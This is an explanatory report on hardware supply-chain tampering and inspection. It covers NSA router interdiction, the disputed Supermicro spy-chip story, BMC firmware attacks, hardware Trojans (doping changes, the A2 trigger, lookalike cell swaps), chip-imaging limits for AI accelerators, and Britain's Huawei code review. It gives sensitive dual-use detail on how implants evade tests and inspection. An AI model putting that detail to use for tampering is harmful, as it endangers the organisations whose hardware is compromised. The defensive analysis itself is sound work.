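The NSA has tampered with other countries' equipment too. *Stealthy Techniques Can Crack Some of SIGINT's Hardest Targets* (2010), an item from an internal NSA newsletter, describes how the agency intercepted servers and routers on their way to a target and took them to a secret location. Staff there installed beacon implants, which later contact the NSA over a network, then repacked the devices and sent them on to the customer. The journalist Glenn Greenwald published the item in 2014 from documents supplied by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. Engadget's *Latest Snowden leak reveals the NSA intercepted and bugged Cisco routers* (2014) identifies the equipment in one of its photographs as a Cisco router. In *Cisco CEO asks Obama to curb NSA surveillance*, Scuiletti (2014) reports that Cisco's chief executive, John Chambers, then wrote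 to President Obama to complain that such allegations were damaging confidence in American technology.

According to The Intercept's *Everybody Does It*, which reviewed the Snowden documents in 2019, the NSA learned that Syria's state telephone company had ordered equipment for its internet backbone, and the agency fitted the equipment with beacons in transit. Several months after delivery, one of the beacons made contact. The NSA found that it could also get into the national mobile network, and it began collecting records of whom subscribers called and where they were.

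A beacon of this kind needs a route back to its owner, which an air-gapped network does not provide. The NSA considered this problem, and its 2007 list of possible projects includes attaching a short-range radio to a hard drive and communicating with it through malicious firmware.

Interception is nevertheless most attractive against isolated targets, because ordinary hacking over the internet cannot reach them. In a slide about finding ways into separated networks, the NSA (2013) describes a shipment for a classified internet telephone system. Analysts studied how the target bought its hardware, identified an order and traced it to a supplier in China, and a team intercepted the shipment overseas. Buyers could make this much harder by hiding the destination of an order or by collecting equipment at random from ordinary stock.

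The Intercept also found claims that Germany's foreign intelligence agency had set up front companies by 2005 to gain access to computer components, and that France's had supplied computers and fax machines to Senegal's security services and by 2004 could read everything the machines processed. The French claim came from a source with only indirect access, so it is weaker evidence than the NSA's account of its own work.

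### Bloomberg's reports on Supermicro

In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported a much larger operation. It claimed that agents of China's People's Liberation Army had got chips onto server boards at Chinese factories that made the boards for Supermicro, a California company. The altered servers had supposedly gone to more than 30 American companies. Krebs (2018) describes the alleged chip as the size of a grain of rice. Fortune (2018) adds that it was disguised as a signal conditioning coupler, an ordinary small component.

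In Bloomberg's account, security testers found the chips while examining servers from Elemental, a video-compression company that Amazon was about to buy. Bloomberg said the chips could alter a server's operating system and let spies control it remotely. It also said that affected servers had reached Apple, Defense Department data centres and the CIA's drone operations.

Bloomberg relied on 17 unnamed people, including government officials and company insiders. When the story came under attack, Bloomberg replied that it had spent more than a year on the reporting and conducted over 100 interviews. It has never withdrawn the story.

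Amazon, Apple and Supermicro all rejected the report in unusually specific terms. Apple (2018) wrote that it had investigated each time Bloomberg's reporters contacted it and had found "absolutely no evidence". In a passage reprinted in Appleosophy's *Broken Down*, Apple suggested that the reporters had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which Apple found an infected driver on a single Supermicro server. AWS's *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek's Erroneous Article* denies that Amazon ever found malicious chips on Supermicro boards or took part in any government investigation. The companies had commercial reasons to deny the story. *AWS, Apple, Supermicro Attack Bloomberg's Spy Chip Report* (Sverdlik, 2018) notes that Supermicro's share price fell by 40% after it came out. But a false denial this detailed would have been a serious risk for a listed company, and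 the companies could have issued vaguer statements.

The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies, which is weaker than finding for themselves that no such chips existed. In December an outside firm examined old and new Supermicro boards and reported finding no malicious chips, according to iMore's *Did China hardware-hack Supermicro servers used by Apple and Amazon?* (2018). The audit is evidence against a widespread operation, but it could not rule out that a few altered boards had gone to chosen customers.

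Two of the people Bloomberg quoted by name publicly doubted its conclusions. One of them, the hardware security trainer Joe FitzPatrick, was also sceptical of a follow-up story, in which Bloomberg alleged that an American telecommunications company had found an implant in a Supermicro server's network connector.

Bloomberg returned to the subject in February 2021 with wider claims. Schneier's *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* quotes its report that 14 former law enforcement and intelligence officials knew of a long federal investigation into China's use of Supermicro products. Around 2012 the FBI had begun monitoring the communications of a small group of Supermicro workers under secret warrants. The article also mentioned other manufacturers, including Lenovo. The title of Hackett (2021), *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*, indicates that he was unconvinced.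 Such an investigation shows that officials were suspicious, but it does not show that anyone had altered a board.

Nobody has publicly produced one of the boards, which is the strongest reason to doubt the story. If more than 30 companies had received them, hundreds of people could have photographed one. Schneier (2018), in *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*, argued that a picture would have appeared within weeks if the chips had been on boards in large numbers. The Moscow implants were among the most closely guarded secrets in Washington, yet television news reported them eight months after their discovery, and the National Cryptologic Museum now displays one of the metal bars. The large operation that Bloomberg described in 2018 probably did not happen, though a small one that the government has kept classified remains possible.

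### Whether such a chip could work

Many people who doubted the story still thought the attack was technically possible. Nicholas Weaver, a security researcher at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, told The Intercept that an attack like the one Bloomberg described would have worked.

Two researchers built devices to test the idea. At a conference in Germany in December 2018, Trammell Hudson demonstrated a small circuit on the connection between a Supermicro board's BMC and the flash chip that stores the BMC's firmware. The circuit changed some of the data as the BMC read it, and the BMC then carried out Hudson's commands. In 2019 Monta Elkins soldered a chip about 5 mm across onto the board of a Cisco firewall, using about $200 worth of tools and parts. When the firewall started, the chip imitated an administrator at the maintenance port and created an account for Elkins.

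Each man worked on a single device in front of him. They showed that an implant needs few parts and little money, but not that an attacker could add one to thousands of boards without a factory's engineers, inspectors or customers noticing. Eva Galperin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, calls tampering during manufacture plausible but highly risky for the attacker, who has many safer methods.

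The BMC is an attractive target because it already controls the server, so an implant only has to change what the BMC does. Such an implant can be very simple. It needs little code of its own and does not have to be tailored to the server's operating system. Most owners also inspect the BMC much less often than the main operating system.

To make such implants less useful, Weaver proposed that the American government buy only computers in which the main processor is the sole component that has to be trustworthy, and require American companies to make that processor in the United States. A malicious chip elsewhere on the board could then not take control. His examples are Apple's iPhone and Intel's Boot Guard, which checks a computer's start-up firmware. In an AI server, at least the accelerators would also have to be trustworthy, because they hold the weights. The plan also does little against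 sabotage, since a compromised BMC could still cut the power.

### Firmware attacks without an added chip

An attacker who can change the BMC's firmware usually doesn't need to add a chip. The change doesn't show up in photographs or X-rays, and the attacker can copy it to any number of servers at no extra cost.

American intelligence agencies were worried about malicious firmware long before the Supermicro story. The Intercept quotes a 2012 page from their internal encyclopedia that appears to describe malicious start-up firmware from both China and Russia. The page also lists versions of firmware from two suppliers, AMI and Phoenix, as "compromised", which may mean only that American spies knew of flaws in them. AMI replied that the document concerned old systems and that security had improved greatly since 2012.

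AMI also writes BMC software, which many server manufacturers use. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in it that let an attacker who could reach the BMC over a network skip the login and take full control. By June, CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, had added the flaw to its list of those that attackers were exploiting.

Supermicro's BMCs are supposed to reject firmware that lacks the company's signature. In September 2025 the security company Binarly published two ways to make them accept altered firmware. Both required administrator access to the BMC. One bypassed a fix that Supermicro had issued that January. The other defeated the board's root of trust, so the mechanism meant to detect altered firmware would have accepted it as genuine. Nothing suggests that Supermicro left these flaws on purpose.

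Attackers have used malicious BMC firmware in practice. In December 2021 the Iranian security company Amnpardaz described iLOBleed, a program it had found in the BMCs of HP servers. The program wiped the servers' disks repeatedly. When administrators tried to update the BMC, it kept the old version and falsely reported that the new one had been installed. Like Stuxnet, the program could do its damage behind an air gap.

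Isolation makes the AMI flaw harder to exploit, though an insider or malware on a drive could still reach the BMC. Hudson told The Intercept that many systems never receive a firmware update after they ship, so a flaw in an old version can remain exploitable for as long as the equipment is running.

An added chip still has a few advantages over altered firmware. It survives when the owner installs clean firmware. It can include a radio, which firmware cannot create on a board without suitable hardware. And if it changes data only on the way to the BMC, as in Hudson's demonstration, the flash chip still contains the genuine firmware and will pass an inspection. Boards whose root of trust checks the firmware after reading it should detect a crude version of this attack. For most purposes, however, altered firmware is cheaper and harder to trace to its source, which is another reason to doubt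 that China would have put chips on thousands of boards.

### What board inspection can catch

No single method of inspection covers both added hardware and altered firmware, and every method needs something to compare the board with.

| Method | What it can catch | What it misses | What it needs for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Extra or different parts on the surface | Parts under heat sinks or inside other components | Pictures of a clean board of the same revision |
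| X-ray | Hidden parts and wiring | Altered firmware; a chip of the right shape with different circuits | X-rays of a clean board, or the design files |
| Weighing | Large additions, such as a device inside a power supply | Small chips | The normal spread of weights among clean units |
| Electrical tests | A part that changes the timing, resistance or power use of a circuit | A dormant part that draws almost no current | Measurements from several clean boards |
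| Reading the firmware | Altered contents of a flash chip | Changes made between the flash chip and the processor | The manufacturer's fingerprints of genuine versions |

Photographs are the cheapest method and would probably have caught Elkins's chip. They would have missed the Moscow implants, because the metal bar looked like a single piece. X-rays revealed those implants, but a modern server board has many layers of wiring and hundreds of parts, so its X-ray contains far more detail than a typewriter's. Software can compare two images and mark the differences, and an engineer then decides which ones matter.

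Weighing a board is almost useless for detecting a small implant. A component of one cubic millimetre weighs a few milligrams. If differences in solder and parts normally make the weight of a one-kilogram board vary by a tenth of a percent, that variation is one gram, hundreds of times the weight of the implant.

Reading the firmware is the most useful addition to a visual check, provided the inspector reads the flash chip directly. If the inspector copies the firmware through the BMC instead, malicious firmware can supply a clean copy. Some areas of the chip hold serial numbers and settings that differ from one server to the next. The manufacturer's fingerprints cannot cover these areas, so the inspector has to examine them separately.

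FitzPatrick doubts that a perfect reference exists. He told The Intercept that a server has dozens of components with firmware and hundreds of active components. He said only destructive testing against a known good example could clear it completely, and that defining such an example is "difficult to impossible". Manufacturers also change suppliers during production, so two untampered boards of the same model may contain different parts. NSA engineers had the same difficulty when they argued about whether extra circuits were a bug or memory.

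The right reference for checking a board depends on where someone might have tampered with it. If someone altered the board in transit, the owner can compare it with boards bought through another route or with a record of the same board made before shipping. If someone altered every board at the factory, they will all look alike, so the owner needs the original design files. Even a comparison with those files will not reveal a change inside a chip that has the right shape and markings. Apple takes images of some of its servers during manufacture, which gives it a record from before most people could tamper with them.

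Inspecting only a sample works against widespread tampering but not against a few chosen targets. Of the roughly 250 typewriters at the Moscow embassy, 13 had implants. An inspector who picked 20 at random would have had about one chance in three of finding none, and would have needed to examine about 50 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. In a delivery of 5,000 servers with five altered ones, a sample of 50 would have only a 5% chance of including any of the five:

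1 − (4,950 / 5,000)^5 ≈ 0.05

Seals reduce the number of boards that need full inspection after shipping, because staff can concentrate on packages that someone may have opened. Maneki writes that after GUNMAN the NSA expanded its work on tamper-evident packaging and began to train its customers to use it. Customers needed the training, as an NSA chemist found in the spring of 1984 when she asked the man in charge of encryption keys on the warship USS Mount Whitney where he stored them. He had taken them all out of their tamper-proof canister, and he told her that the special plastic bags were very good for keeping fish bait.

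## Looking for altered circuits inside a chip

Board inspection stops at the outside of each chip because the transistors inside are too small to see with light or an ordinary X-ray machine. To look for a hardware Trojan, an inspector has to take much more detailed images of the silicon and compare them with the design.

Researchers have practised on hardware Trojans they made themselves. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. The most useful public test of inspection is *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023), in which one side hid changes and the other searched for them.

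### Forty hidden changes

The foundry receives a layout file that specifies the shapes in every layer of the chip. Most of the logic consists of standard cells, ready-made blocks of a few transistors that each do something simple, such as turning a 0 into a 1. A library for one manufacturing process typically has hundreds of types of cell, and a chip contains hundreds of thousands of copies or more. Someone who obtained the file on its way to the foundry, or at the foundry, could swap one cell for another of the same width without changing anything around it.

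Thorben Moos, one of the researchers, had designed several chips for his doctorate and had a foundry make them. The team used chips from four generations of manufacturing technology, which the industry labels, from oldest to newest, 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre). Nobody can rewire a finished chip, so Moos altered the design files, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains. The searchers therefore compared unaltered chips with altered files, the reverse of a real inspection, in which the chip would be the altered one. This doesn't affect the comparison, which only looks for places where the chip and the file differ.

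The search went as follows.

1. The searchers removed material from the chip with chemical and mechanical methods until they could see its lowest layers from the back. This destroyed the chip.
2. They took several thousand pictures of those layers with a scanning electron microscope.
3. They joined the pictures and laid them precisely over the design file, which they found difficult.
4. Software cut out the image of each cell and compared it with a reference image of the type that the file named for that spot.
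5. People looked at the cells that the software had flagged.

The searchers did not know what kind of change to expect or where. They found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the 28 nm chip. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million, or about one in 3,000.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes the same images with a new comparison method. Its results and the original ones cover the 24 of the 40 changes in which Moos had swapped one working cell for another.

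| Chip | Swaps found in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Swaps found in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 of 6 | 136 | 6 of 6 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 of 6 | 6 | 6 of 6 | More than 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 of 6 | 11 | 6 of 6 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 3 of 6 | 343 | 6 of 6 | 91 |

The 2023 team found all of the other 16 changes, which probably involved filler cells, which occupy otherwise empty space on a chip. The team therefore found only half of the swaps on the newest chip.

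Dorschel and colleagues apparently worked without a clean room or a microscope built for imaging chips, and they suggested both as improvements. On the 28 nm chip, a single hair or speck of dust can hide a whole row of cells. They ran the computing on a laptop, and the work took about five hours for the 90 nm chip and about 26 for the 28 nm one, including two to four hours of human review. Preparing and imaging the chip is the expensive part, because it ties up costly equipment and skilled operators for long periods.

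### Swaps that look identical

Researchers at Ruhr University Bochum hoped that cleaner images and machine learning would expose the three missed changes. Dorschel and colleagues found them without machine learning, but also showed that better images cannot solve the whole problem.

Their method ignores most of the image and records only the positions of the vias, small vertical metal connections that show up as bright dots. They averaged about 50 examples of each type of cell to remove blemishes, then compared every two types that had the same width but did different things. The similarity score is the share of vias that match:

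similarity = matching vias / all vias in both cells

A score of 1 means the via patterns are the same. If 12 of 16 vias match, the score is 0.75. The average score was 0.35 to 0.37 on the three older chips and 0.5 at 28 nm. Five pairs of cells on the 28 nm chip scored 1, as did one pair each at 90 and 40 nm. The closest pair at 65 nm scored 0.97. In most of these lookalike pairs, one cell outputs a 1 wherever the other outputs a 0. Reversing a single signal in the right place can be enough for an attack.

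Dorschel and colleagues demonstrated a hardware Trojan by altering the layout of Ibex, a small open-source processor. Two swaps at 28 nm, or three at 65 nm, made the circuit that checks a program's permissions approve every request. They never had the chip made. The Trojan also has no trigger, so it would be exposed as soon as a program attempted a forbidden operation and the operation succeeded. A version triggered by a signal would need many more swaps.

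The 2023 hit rate overstates how often the method would catch a skilled attacker, because the red team replaced cells more or less at random. A real attacker would study the library first and choose a pair of cells that look the same. The perfect score in 2026 has the same limitation. The new method is also not better in every respect. Dorschel and colleagues write that it reduces false alarms on three of the four chips, but their own figures show a reduction on only two, and at 65 nm it misidentified thousands of bright blemishes as vias.

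The designer can prevent these swaps by leaving the lookalike cells out of the design. An attacker who inserted one would then have to replace a cell that looks different. Dorschel and colleagues barred nine types of cell from their 28 nm design, which increased the chip's area by only 0.013% and its power use by only 0.022%. A company could require this when commissioning its own accelerator, but a buyer of finished accelerators depends on the manufacturer having done it years earlier.

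Accelerators are made with much newer processes than 28 nm. Dorschel and colleagues expect lookalikes to become more common as cells shrink and their patterns become more regular, but this is a reasonable guess rather than an established trend, because they tested only one 28 nm library.

The images also cover only the lowest layers. A modern chip has many layers of wiring above its transistors, and an attacker could reroute a wire there without changing any cell. To find such a change, the inspector would have to image the upper layers too, removing them one at a time.

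### Changes to the doping

Foundries add small amounts of other elements, called dopants, to silicon to control how it conducts electricity. Becker and colleagues showed that an attacker could alter a chip by changing only the type of dopant in a few transistors. This can leave a transistor permanently on or off. The attacker adds no wires or transistors, and the chip looks the same in every wiring layer. In a 2013 talk, Becker said the change requires no extra space or power.

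Threatpost's *researchers develop undetectable hardware trojans* reports that researchers tried the method on Intel's design for the random number generator in its Ivy Bridge processors. The generator is a good target because nobody knows in advance what its output should be. Suppose an attacker froze most of the circuit, so that each 128-bit encryption key depended on only 32 unpredictable bits. The generator's scrambling could still make the keys look random to a tester, but there would be only 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, possible keys. An attacker who could try a billion a second would find the right one in under five seconds. For an air-gapped facility, which moves encrypted drives between sites, this could be worse than a Trojan that leaks a single key.

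The team claimed that its Trojans would withstand even fine-grained optical inspection. Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014), in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits*, soon made a chip that used the same principle and found that an electron microscope or a focused ion beam could tell the dopant types apart. Engineers who analyse chip failures already used this effect, called passive voltage contrast, in which differently connected regions charge differently under the beam and so appear lighter or darker.

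A doping change is thus visible in principle but easy to miss in practice. Sugawara and colleagues examined a chip they had made for the purpose. Dorschel and colleagues left the technique out of their study because they expect images good enough to show doping to be costly and difficult to get across a whole die, the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits. An inspector with a limited budget could use the technique on a few critical blocks, such as the random number generator and the root of trust, and accept ordinary images for the rest.

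### A Trojan in a single gate

An attacker can hardly build a complicated trigger out of doping changes, because they only convert existing circuits. Most doping Trojans are therefore active all the time, and ordinary tests have a fair chance of detecting them. *A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) describes a Trojan that adds circuitry to the chip but stays inactive until the attacker triggers it.

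The usual design for a delayed trigger is a digital counter, which takes hundreds of gates (circuits that each perform one logical operation). A2 replaces the counter with a few transistors and a capacitor, which stores electric charge, all in the space of one gate. Each time a chosen wire switches, a little charge flows into the capacitor. When the voltage passes a threshold, the circuit changes one stored bit elsewhere in the processor. The charge constantly leaks away, so occasional switching doesn't set off the trigger, and the trigger resets itself after an attack.

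The design uses a small capacitor that fills up and then shares its charge with a larger one. If V is the large capacitor's voltage and V_DD is the supply voltage, each switch raises V by

ΔV = C_small × (V_DD − V) / (C_small + C_large)

If the large capacitor is nine times the size of the small one and there is no leak, each switch closes a tenth of the remaining gap to the supply voltage. After seven switches the voltage has passed half the supply voltage, since 1 − 0.9^7 ≈ 0.52. The attacker can choose other sizes to make the trigger more or less sensitive.

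Yang and colleagues built A2 into a small open-source processor, the OR1200, and had the chip made. They attached the capacitor to a wire that rarely switches in normal programs and targeted the bit that separates ordinary programs from the operating system. A specially written program with no privileges could then give itself full control. A varied set of standard test programs did not trigger the attack.

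A2 would be harder to use in an enclave that runs only signed code, because attackers would first have to get the triggering program approved. A circuit triggered by a pattern in the data rather than in the code might avoid this problem, but its designer would have to predict how the facility's software would handle the data.

### Why tests and power measurements miss rare triggers

A functional test feeds inputs to a chip and checks the outputs. It can reveal a dormant Trojan only if the inputs happen to activate it. A trigger that depends on one rare value is hard to hit by chance, and one that depends on a sequence of events is far harder. Suppose a wire has a one in a thousand chance of switching in any given operation, and the Trojan activates only if the wire switches in seven operations in a row. If the chances are independent, random testing succeeds about once in 10^21 attempts.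 At a billion attempts a second, that takes about 30,000 years.

Testers can improve on random inputs by concentrating on wires that seldom switch. But an attacker can build a trigger that combines several such wires, as in the multi-stage versions of A2 that Yang and colleagues describe. An attacker can also make the trigger work only on some chips or at some temperatures, in which case a test on one chip is weak evidence about the next.

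Power measurements have a different problem. The idea is to compare a suspect chip's power use with that of a clean one, since extra circuits draw extra current. This works for large Trojans in simple circuits. An accelerator with ten billion cells that draws 1,000 watts uses on average a ten-millionth of a watt per cell:

1,000 W / 10,000,000,000 cells = 0.0000001 W per cell

Two unaltered chips of the same model might easily differ in power draw by 1%, or 10 watts, because no manufacturing process is perfectly uniform. That is 100 million times as much as one extra cell would use, and a dormant cell draws less than an active one. The comparison also needs a clean chip, and Becker notes the difficulty in the slides by asking "How to get it?"

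Other researchers have proposed defences specifically against A2. *On-Chip Analog Trojan Detection Framework for Microprocessor Trustworthiness* (Hou, He and colleagues, 2018) proposes building a detector into the processor. *T-TER* (2019) proposes laying out the wires an attacker would want to tap so that tampering is evident. Both defences give the attacker more work, but the untrusted foundry receives them as part of the chip's layout. If it understood them, it could try to remove or imitate them.

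Microscopy may be better for detecting A2, since the extra gate must take up space on the chip. Comparing images of the chip with the layout file should reveal a gate where the file has empty space or a filler cell. Electrical tests and microscopy therefore work best together. Dorschel and colleagues recommend routine electrical tests for every chip because they are cheap, with microscopy added where the stakes justify it.

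### X-ray imaging

If inspectors could see inside a chip without destroying it, they could check every accelerator before it goes into service. Infrared light passes through silicon, but its resolution is too low to show individual transistors. X-rays can resolve much more, and the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland holds the record for resolution.

The institute's researchers use ptychography because no lens can focus X-rays finely enough for this work. They move the sample through the beam in small overlapping steps and record how it scatters the X-rays at each step, and a computer then works out the structure. They repeat this from many angles to get a three-dimensional image, as in a hospital scan. The X-rays come from a synchrotron, a building-sized machine that few places have.

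In 2017 Holler and colleagues used this method on an Intel chip. *SLS-2*, which describes plans to upgrade the synchrotron, reports a resolution of 15 nm over a region 10 micrometres (0.01 mm) across. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography (APT) for three-dimensional nanoscale X-ray imaging* (2022) reports that the chip was made with a 22 nm process. The institute later imaged a 16 nm chip at 18.9 nm resolution, using a technique that works on flat samples without cutting out a piece first.

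Aidukas and colleagues reached a resolution of 4 nm in 2024. According to the Paul Scherrer Institute's *New X-ray world record*, progress had stalled for years because the beam wobbled slightly during each exposure and blurred the picture. The team replaced each long exposure with many short ones, worked out the beam's position in each, and added up those that matched. The sample was a pillar less than 5 micrometres wide, cut from a commercial chip with an ion beam. Cutting it out damaged the chip, though the X-rays themselves may do little damage. Physics Today reports that collecting the data took 40 hours and that an upgraded synchrotron could in theory reduce this to one.

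NIST is working on a version that fits in a laboratory. In *Using a 4-megapixel hybrid photon counting detector* (2026), Fonseca, Levine and colleagues describe a modified electron microscope that fires its beam at a thin layer of platinum on the back of the chip. The platinum gives off X-rays, which pass through the circuits to a detector. With a new detector, the team imaged a volume of about 1,200 cubic micrometres in just over 10 hours, compared with about 240 hours for the old one. The team thinks the new one could have produced a similar image in less than two hours. The resolution was 75 to 80 nm, enough for the 160 nm wires in an old 130 nm chip. The team had first thinned the chip until only six layers of circuitry were left, so this method also destroyed the sample.

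Finer resolution costs a great deal of time because of the physics. *A tabletop X-ray tomography instrument for nanometer-scale imaging* explains that the number of X-ray photons needed for a given volume rises with the fourth power of the resolution. To get from 80 nm to 4 nm, an instrument would need

(80 / 4)^4 = 160,000 times as many photons

and a source small enough for the sharper image would also produce fewer of them.

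IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, set up a programme called RAVEN to speed up the imaging of whole chips. Machine learning may also help. *Attentional Ptycho-Tomography* proposes a neural network that reconstructs chips from less data and with less computing. The method is promising for factories that want to check their own process, but riskier for finding Trojans, because a network that has learned what circuits normally look like may fill a gap in the data with a normal circuit where the chip has been altered. Dorschel and colleagues mention an approach by Vashistha and colleagues that addresses part of this problem by building specially protected cells into a chip, so that the software can learn from that chip itself.

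### The size of an accelerator

Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator has about 208 billion transistors on two dies of roughly 800 square millimetres each. The same package holds eight stacks of memory, each with eight or more thin dies. It therefore contains more than 60 pieces of silicon, and an attacker could have altered any of them.

The table shows how long one instrument would need for just the two main dies (1.6 billion square micrometres in total) at the speeds the researchers achieved or projected.

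| Method | Area per run | Resolution | Time per run | Time for two dies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss synchrotron, 2024 | At most 20 square micrometres | 4 nm | 40 hours | 365,000 years |
| The same after the upgrade, in theory | At most 20 square micrometres | 4 nm | 1 hour | 9,000 years |
| NIST laboratory instrument, 2026 | About 250 square micrometres | 75–80 nm | 10 hours | 7,000 years |

The NIST instrument's images would also be too coarse to show the transistors. None of these methods could be used to check deliveries, even if they were a thousand times faster. In *High-resolution, Data-driven 3D X-ray Imaging of Microchips using Ptychography* (2025), Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues acknowledge that such methods are too slow for large-scale inspection. They hope to speed them up by making use of the regular, flat layers in chips.

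Electron microscopes are much faster, but searching an accelerator would still be an enormous job. If half of its transistors are in logic and each logic cell has ten transistors, it contains about ten billion cells, about 7,000 times as many as the four test chips together. The search would require tens of millions of pictures. At the 2023 rate of one false alarm in 3,000 cells, the software would flag more than three million unaltered cells. Checking those at one a minute would take one person almost 30 working years for each accelerator.

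An inspector could reduce the work by concentrating on the root of trust, the key storage and the circuits that isolate memory. Attestation depends on these parts, and they take up a small part of the die. Inspecting them would do little against sabotage, because an attacker could put a fault in any of the units that multiply numbers. But an accelerator contains thousands of copies of those units, and software could compare them to find one that had been altered. The comparison would not detect a change made to every copy.

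### How many chips to destroy

Since microscopy ruins the chip, an owner can only check a sample. Suppose 10 chips in a delivery of 10,000 have a Trojan, and the inspector always recognises one. If the inspector destroys n chips at random, the chance of finding at least one altered chip is approximately

1 − (1 − n / 10,000)^10

With n = 100, this is about 10%. To reach 95%, the inspector has to destroy about 2,600 chips, more than a quarter of the delivery. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would cost $78 million.

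| Altered chips among 10,000 | Chips to destroy for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 10 | 2,600 |
| 100 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 29 |
| 10,000 | 1 |

The foundry prints circuits from masks, which work like photographic negatives. A change to the masks affects every chip made with them, so inspecting one chip can be enough to find it. If the attacker wants to alter only a few chips, the foundry needs a second set of masks, which is expensive and hard to hide. Making a separate batch of altered chips somewhere else and swapping them in during packaging or transport is probably easier.

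Destroying a handful of chips from each production batch is therefore a sensible check on the foundry. If the threat is someone who swaps ten chips on their way to one customer, the owner would do better to spend the money on guarding shipments and hiding where each chip is going. The inspector also has to pick the samples after delivery, because a dishonest supplier would choose clean ones.

If only one company uses a custom accelerator, an attacker at the foundry could target that company alone by changing the masks, but every chip would then contain evidence of the change.

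All of this assumes that the inspector recognises an altered chip. If dust hides half of the changes at random, destroying 2,600 chips gives a 75% chance of success instead of 95%, and destroying twice as many brings it back to 95%. If the attacker has swapped two cells that look identical, destroying more chips does not help, because the inspector will miss the swap in every chip.

### The file that defines a clean chip

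Every comparison in this section needs a reference the inspector can trust. The 2023 researchers had one because Moos had drawn the layouts himself. Dorschel and colleagues likewise assume a trustworthy design and do not consider threats from disloyal engineers, compromised design software or malicious blocks from outside suppliers.

A back door already in the approved design would pass inspection, because the chip would match the design file. Even perfect images of the chip would not help, since the comparison tests only whether the foundry built the chip as designed.

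An inspector could try to work out from the images what the circuit does, but with billions of cells this would be a huge project. An undocumented function is also not necessarily malicious. Engineers build in special access for testing and repair, and a deliberate back door could look much the same. People with access to the original design code and its history are far better placed to find one.

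The reference file also needs protection. An attacker who changed both the file that goes to the foundry and the copy in the designer's archive would leave no difference to find. Dorschel and colleagues therefore want designers to sign their layouts digitally, restrict who can open them and keep a log of every change. They rank these controls ahead of any inspection because the controls reduce the opportunities for tampering. A trusted factory would reduce those opportunities further.

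Buyers of commercial accelerators usually have no reference layout to compare a chip with, because layouts are among a chip company's most valuable secrets. Nvidia could compare sample chips with its own design files and publish the result, which would be useful evidence against tampering at the foundry. But this would not reassure a government that suspects Nvidia itself, because Nvidia would have supplied both the chip and the files used to check it. A company that suspects any other chipmaker would have the same problem.

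## Suspected foreign suppliers: Huawei in Britain and Nvidia in China

Britain faced this problem with Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone-network equipment. Britain arranged for vetted engineers to read the company's source code, the text that programmers write and a compiler turns into working software. China has since raised similar suspicions about Nvidia's accelerators. Neither government has published proof of a deliberate back door.

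### Huawei's laboratory in Banbury

The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010. It belonged to Huawei's British subsidiary, so Huawei could keep its code in its own building, and it worked within a budget agreed with Huawei. But the government controlled who read the code. Staff needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services, and GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, led the appointment of senior managers.

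From 2014 an Oversight Board reported every year to the government's national security adviser. Ciaran Martin, head of GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), chaired it, with a senior Huawei executive as his deputy. The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2018* (2018) explains that GCHQ had the final say if members disagreed. The accountants Ernst & Young checked each year whether Huawei's headquarters was interfering with HCSEC. They found no major concerns, though Huawei had missed the 12-week target for supplying hardware four times. They did not assess the technical work, which GCHQ reviewed itself.

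The engineers could examine source code, equipment and working replicas of the operators' networks. They completed 27 product evaluations in 2017 and 39 in 2018, when the centre had 38 staff. The NCSC wanted them to evaluate every relevant product at least once every two years.

For some time the reviewers in Banbury didn't have all the code, because Huawei's headquarters had been sending only a subset of what was in its archives. The Oversight Board made Huawei deliver everything again by December 2017, and every new package contained more code than before.

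The Board's conclusions became less favourable as the engineers learned more. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Puts Huawei on the Naughty Step for Security Issues* notes that the three reports before 2018 had found that the risks were mitigated. Digital Watch's *UK Huawei Oversight Board issues annual report* summarises the 2020 report. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2021) describes the work done in 2020.

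| Report | Main conclusion |
|---|---|
| 2015 to 2017 | Risks to national security mitigated |
| 2018 | Only "limited assurance", because of unrepeatable builds and badly managed third-party software |
| 2019 | Limited assurance again; several hundred vulnerabilities and issues, and no material progress on the 2018 problems |
| 2020 | Still limited assurance |
| 2021 | Progress on particular faults, including binary equivalence, but no overall improvement in quality |

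### Binary equivalence

Network equipment runs a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. A dishonest supplier could show reviewers clean source code and ship a binary containing extra code. To rule this out, the centre tried to establish binary equivalence, which means that the reviewed source code produces the installed binary.

1. Huawei hands over the source code, the compiler and all the other tools and settings it used.
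2. The centre builds the software itself.
3. It compares the result with the version that Huawei released to customers.
4. Its engineers explain every difference. Some are harmless, such as a time of day that the compiler wrote into the file, so the two binaries don't have to be identical.
5. The operators confirm that their equipment runs the released version.

The centre got stuck because Huawei's build process was not repeatable. According to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* (2019), Huawei's build computers contained old source code and leftovers from earlier builds. Some of its tools were long out of support, and some compilers could produce different results from the same source. Components with the same version number could differ significantly. The centre could not easily recreate this environment in Banbury.

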